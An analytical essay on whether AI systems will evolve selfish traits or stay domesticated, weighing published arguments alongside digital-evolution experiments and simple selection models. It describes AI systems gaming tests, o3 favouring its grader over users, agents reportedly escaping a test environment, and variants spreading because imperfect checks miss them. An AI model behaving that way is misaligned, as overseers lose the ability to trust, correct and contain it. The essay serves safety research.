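Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He argues that breeders have little choice when competitors will overtake anyone who selects for safety at the expense of performance. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument about terminology, because a company under pressure still has preferences and can still reject a product. But the pressure matters whatever we call it, to a degree that depends on what customers and regulators will punish.

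In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry addressed the question in *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS. Like Boudry and Friederich, they distinguish breeder selection from ecosystem selection. According to the abstract on the website The Living Library, selfish replication in ecosystems "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. They draw on decades of digital evolution experiments, including Tierra, in which parasites evolved. "Reliably" seems too strong for Tierra, since Ray didn't report how many runs produced each type of exploiter.

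Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestication assumes too much central control. In passages quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but the platforms that adapt its model may then select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that domestication can work without central control, as it did when thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties. He also argues that the wide range of human preferences makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way. If someone breeds an addictive AI system, he says, the harm comes from that person's aims and not from blind evolution.

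This is a good reply to the claim about selfishness, but the original designer's goal can still be lost just as thoroughly when other people select for something else. Licence terms on Hugging Face are a small example. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include a copy of the agreement, which restricts certain uses. When the licence label on a model's descendants changes from Gemma, it most often changes to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has those restrictions. Developers made these changes for their own reasons, and the new labels no longer include Google's conditions.

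The Avida experiments support the same conclusion. Ostrowski decided what to reward, so her populations were partly under breeder selection, but they still lost most of the functions she stopped rewarding. Knowing whether people or the environment does the selecting helps to predict what will replace a designed goal, but it doesn't show that the goal will last.

### Judging systems by their behaviour

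Even a single careful breeder has to select for something observable. Boudry published a shorter version of his essay as a commentary in PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, because nobody understands the internal workings well enough. Behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, a test with 10,000 questions has about a 1 per cent chance of triggering it, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

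Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders have always worked this way. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But the history of breeding isn't entirely reassuring. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato breeding has often gone wrong when a dormant gene became active again and made a new variety poisonous. A breeder can destroy a bad potato crop, but an undetected fault in an AI system that millions of people use at once may be much harder to contain.

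An AI system might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system with enough understanding of its situation could do this, but they consider the argument circular because the system would have to be selfish already. Ofria's organisms, which had no wish to survive, show that a population can evolve to pass a test misleadingly even if none of its members begins with a selfish goal.

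In his later essay, Boudry reserves "deception" for false signals that benefit the deceiver's own survival or reproduction. He argues that a deployed language model has no such stake, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. The claim about copies looks too broad. If a misleading answer earns a higher score during training, similar answers become more common, and customers may keep paying for a model that misleads them in ways they like. A designer who wanted honest answers has much the same problem whether or not this counts as deception.

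### Whether intelligence weakens control

The other main dispute is about what people select AI systems for. Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour and milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animals' reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of their paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, adds that domestication made animals more controllable, whereas selection for intelligence will make AI systems better at escaping control. Hendrycks makes a similar comparison with gorillas and tigers, which are stronger than people but depend on human decisions for their survival.

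This is a claim about pleiotropy, where one change affects several traits. If the changes that make a system more capable also make it harder to control, selection for capability will erode control even if nobody wants that. Developers can select for both capability and control if the two can vary separately.

Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Developers have selected them for ability for decades, and they now play far better than any person but are no harder to switch off. However, a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while developers want language-model agents to write software, use computers and persuade people, skills that would also help them avoid control. The chess example shows that greater ability doesn't automatically create an inclination to resist, but we can learn little from it about how much damage a capable system could do if it had that inclination.

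Boudry thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance can come only from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The training of o3 casts doubt on this as a general rule about unwanted motives. Nobody programmed o3 to put its grader's preferences above those of its users, but later versions did so more strongly after part of a single training run. This isn't a desire for dominance, and a model that seeks reward might accept shutdown if it believed its grader rewarded acceptance. But the result shows that ordinary training can change what a model aims at, without blind selection and in much less time than Boudry suggests.

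A better test would follow several series of models as they became more capable, keep their safety training the same throughout, and measure how often they complied with shutdown when they had no sign of being tested. The results would be better evidence than comparisons with chess programs or gorillas.

### Escape from human selection

Everyone in the exchange agrees that ecosystem selection would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, evolution could well make them selfish. Boudry expects some systems to "go feral" eventually, through an accident or a malicious release, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

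Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay also cited the incident in which OpenAI agents left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. These events show that people can lose control of where an AI system runs. For ecosystem selection to begin, the escaped copies would also have to persist, differ from one another and pass on those differences.

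The comparison with animals is only partly reassuring. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated species that return to the wild, says that domestication can reduce an organism's ability to thrive in nature but "is not always a one-way process". AI systems may not have even this disadvantage, because developers are deliberately improving the programming and computer-use skills that an escaped agent would need.

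Boudry expects an arms race instead of a catastrophe, and compares feral AI systems to computer viruses, which have never permanently defeated antivirus software. But his own paper with Friederich lists most computer viruses among the marginal cases of evolution, because they reproduce without variation. People write most of the improvements, so decades of experience with viruses are evidence about contests between programmers, and much weaker evidence about what would happen if the programs evolved.

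Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm, and cites the deaths from air pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power. This disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty and has no bearing on whether the premises are true.

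### Copying errors and deliberate changes

Random copying errors removed many functions in Avida, but such errors should hardly matter for AI. Even living cells copy far more accurately than the organisms in most Avida experiments. Boudry and Friederich report that DNA copying gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and that proofreading and repair reduce this rate to no more than about one in ten billion. In Nelson and Sanford's default runs, Avida miscopied one instruction in 133.

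Software can do better still by storing extra copies. Suppose a file contains a billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next check. A single copy would acquire about 1,000 errors. If the developer stores three copies and the software keeps the majority value at each position, an error survives only where at least two copies flipped. The chance of that is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per bit, so the expected number of errors falls to 0.003. Regular checks stop errors from accumulating, and more copies would reduce them further.

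If an AI system kept its goals in a file separate from everything it learned, error correction could preserve them almost indefinitely while the rest of the system improved. Current language models have no such file, because the same weights hold their knowledge, skills and dispositions. A developer could protect the weights by never training the model again, but then the model would stop improving. A written statement of goals is easy to copy exactly, but a retrained model may interpret the same words, such as "help the user", differently.

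Goals can change as a side effect when people or AI systems deliberately change something else, so the third premise doesn't need copying errors. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes another possibility from the PNAS paper, in which a language model predicts which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then finds and adds the code for them. Bacteria do something similar, though without prediction, when they acquire resistance genes from other lineages. The Darwin Gödel Machine already lets agents choose their own edits, but people set the tests that determine which agents leave descendants.

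Deliberate changes also differ from mutations in that they can strengthen a designed trait. A developer who notices that a model has become less honest can train it to be more honest. Suppose that 80 per cent of responses from a group of deployed systems are honest, and customers' choices between the systems reduce that share by two percentage points with each release. The share rises to 81 per cent if retraining adds three points, but falls to 77 per cent if retraining for programming skill removes another point as a side effect. Selection lowers honesty in both cases, and the transmission term determines whether honesty rises or falls overall.

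As long as developers keep training their systems, the third premise is probably true, because goals will have repeated opportunities to change. But we can't infer from it which way they will change. Evidence from Avida can be misleading on that question, because nothing in Avida repairs a function on purpose.

### Detecting and reversing changes

Repair depends on somebody noticing the problem in time, so the fourth premise is about whether correction outpaces spread. Suppose that systems with an altered goal leave 20 per cent more copies than other systems, and a check removes half of the altered ones in each generation. Their numbers then change by a factor of 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6, per generation, so they die out unless new ones keep arising. If retraining alters the goal in 1 per cent of the other systems' copies per generation, the altered systems settle at about 1.3 per cent of the population.

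More generally, if s is the altered systems' advantage and d is the share of them that the check removes, correction wins when

(1 + s)(1 − d) < 1

which is the same as d > s/(1 + s). With a 20 per cent advantage, the check must remove more than 16.7 per cent of the altered systems per generation. An imperfect check can therefore be enough, provided that it catches every kind of altered system about equally often.

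That condition may not last. Suppose a second kind of altered system has the same advantage, but the check catches only a tenth of its copies. Its numbers grow by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, so it spreads while the first kind stays rare. Szathmáry's institute compares this with antibiotic resistance, and warns that any imperfect control will select most strongly for traits that escape it. Boudry agrees for systems that have gone feral. Ofria's first test shows that selection can also favor such traits while the experimenter still controls everything.

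AI developers can restore an old version of a model exactly, which animal breeders can't do with their animals. If a company discovers that its latest model has become dishonest, it can go back to last month's weights. This is a strong correction, and it could defeat the whole argument if developers always noticed changes in time. But going back also removes any improvements made since, which a company in a competitive market may be reluctant to give up. The company also can't recall copies of public weights that other people have downloaded. Even restoring the weights may not be enough, because an agent can change through its memories, prompts and tools, as SE-Agent did when its accumulated lessons made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

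Retraining preserves more of the improvements, but it corrects only what the developer can detect. Boudry argues that deception reduces an AI system's fitness because laboratories train against it, and he cites rising scores on alignment tests as evidence that domestication is working. Scores should rise if models are becoming more honest, but they could also rise if models are getting better at the tests. In Eicher's simulation, test scores barely differed between honest and partly deceptive populations.

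Ofria's final check on each Avida lineage worked because the computer had a record of every ancestor and could measure the exact trait he cared about. Better detection in AI would require the same kind of record and measurement.

AI researchers generally have neither complete ancestry records nor a good measurement of traits such as honesty. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to work out which language model came from which, and assumes that no intermediate model is missing. Public collections can't guarantee that, because people don't have to publish every version they make. A company could keep complete records of its own models, which would help researchers find the training step at which a trait changed. To study honesty this way, they would still need a good way to measure it.

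### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing whether a whole AI system, including the software around the model, could start to evolve. They list five properties:

- Replication: the system can create copies or new instances by itself.
- Inheritance: prompts, memories, tools, code or model changes persist from one version to the next.
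- Variation: the system can change through rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
- Selection: rewards, tests, sales, survival or the evasion of controls affect which versions persist.
- Access: the system can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's procedures.

Avida has the first four properties but not the last, so researchers can safely let its organisms evolve for thousands of generations. A language model that people retrain and sell has inheritance, variation and selection, but it may be unable to copy itself. The list separates systems that change under supervision from those that could continue evolving without it.

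Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record the history of each agent's prompts, memories, tools, model changes and reward models. An agent could be released only if it could not acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and if its developers could revoke each variant. Before release, developers would also test whether the agent still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar situations.

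Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers for these conditions. That may be right for the two outright bans, on agents acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves unsupervised, because even a low rate of replication could matter. If each unsupervised agent produced 0.9 lasting copies on average, a small outbreak would usually die out, while at 1.1 copies it could keep growing. A small improvement in the agents could push the average above one, so an outright ban leaves more room for error than a numerical limit. A shutdown test does need numbers, including how many situations to test and how many failures to allow, but Rana and Singh don't provide them.

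Their records would mainly improve detection. They wouldn't change what customers reward or make tests of behaviour more accurate, so the second premise could still hold even in a company that followed every rule.

### Mechanisms carry over better than numbers

Several mechanisms from digital evolution apply to AI because they don't depend on how copying works. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

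| Mechanism in digital organisms | Counterpart in AI systems | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded functions decay | Training for other purposes weakens a trait | Training can also repair the trait |
| Shared code protects some functions | Shared weights may preserve or spread a trait | Training can change many weights at once |
| Exploits satisfy the reward | Models exploit flaws in a grader | Models may also represent the grader and plan around it |
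| Parasites exploit other programs | Self-copying agents could exploit one another | People still control most copying |

The evidence on reward exploitation carries over best, because it has occurred in digital organisms, simulated creatures and language models, which have little in common except that they were selected by a proxy for the intended goal. The decay of unrewarded traits has some support from agents that became less safe as they improved at other tasks, although in those studies it was often unclear whether selection or a side effect of training was responsible. Evidence that parasites will evolve among AI agents is much weaker, because it comes from worlds where programs copied themselves and selection favored rapid replication.

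The rates and thresholds from these experiments don't carry over directly to AI. Nelson and Sanford found that populations secured half of the functions at a benefit of about 20 per cent, but that result depended on Avida's copying errors and on the number of instructions in each function. Neither has a close equivalent in a language model, so an AI company couldn't use the 20 per cent figure to decide how much to reward honesty.

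A generation has no single equivalent in AI. It could be one training update, one public release, one round of fine-tuning by another developer or one agent's edit to its own code. A loss that takes 77 generations could take a few hours if a generation is a training update, but would take most of a century if it is a yearly release. To estimate how long a designed goal will last in an AI system, researchers would have to measure the loss in that system, under the training and selection it actually undergoes.
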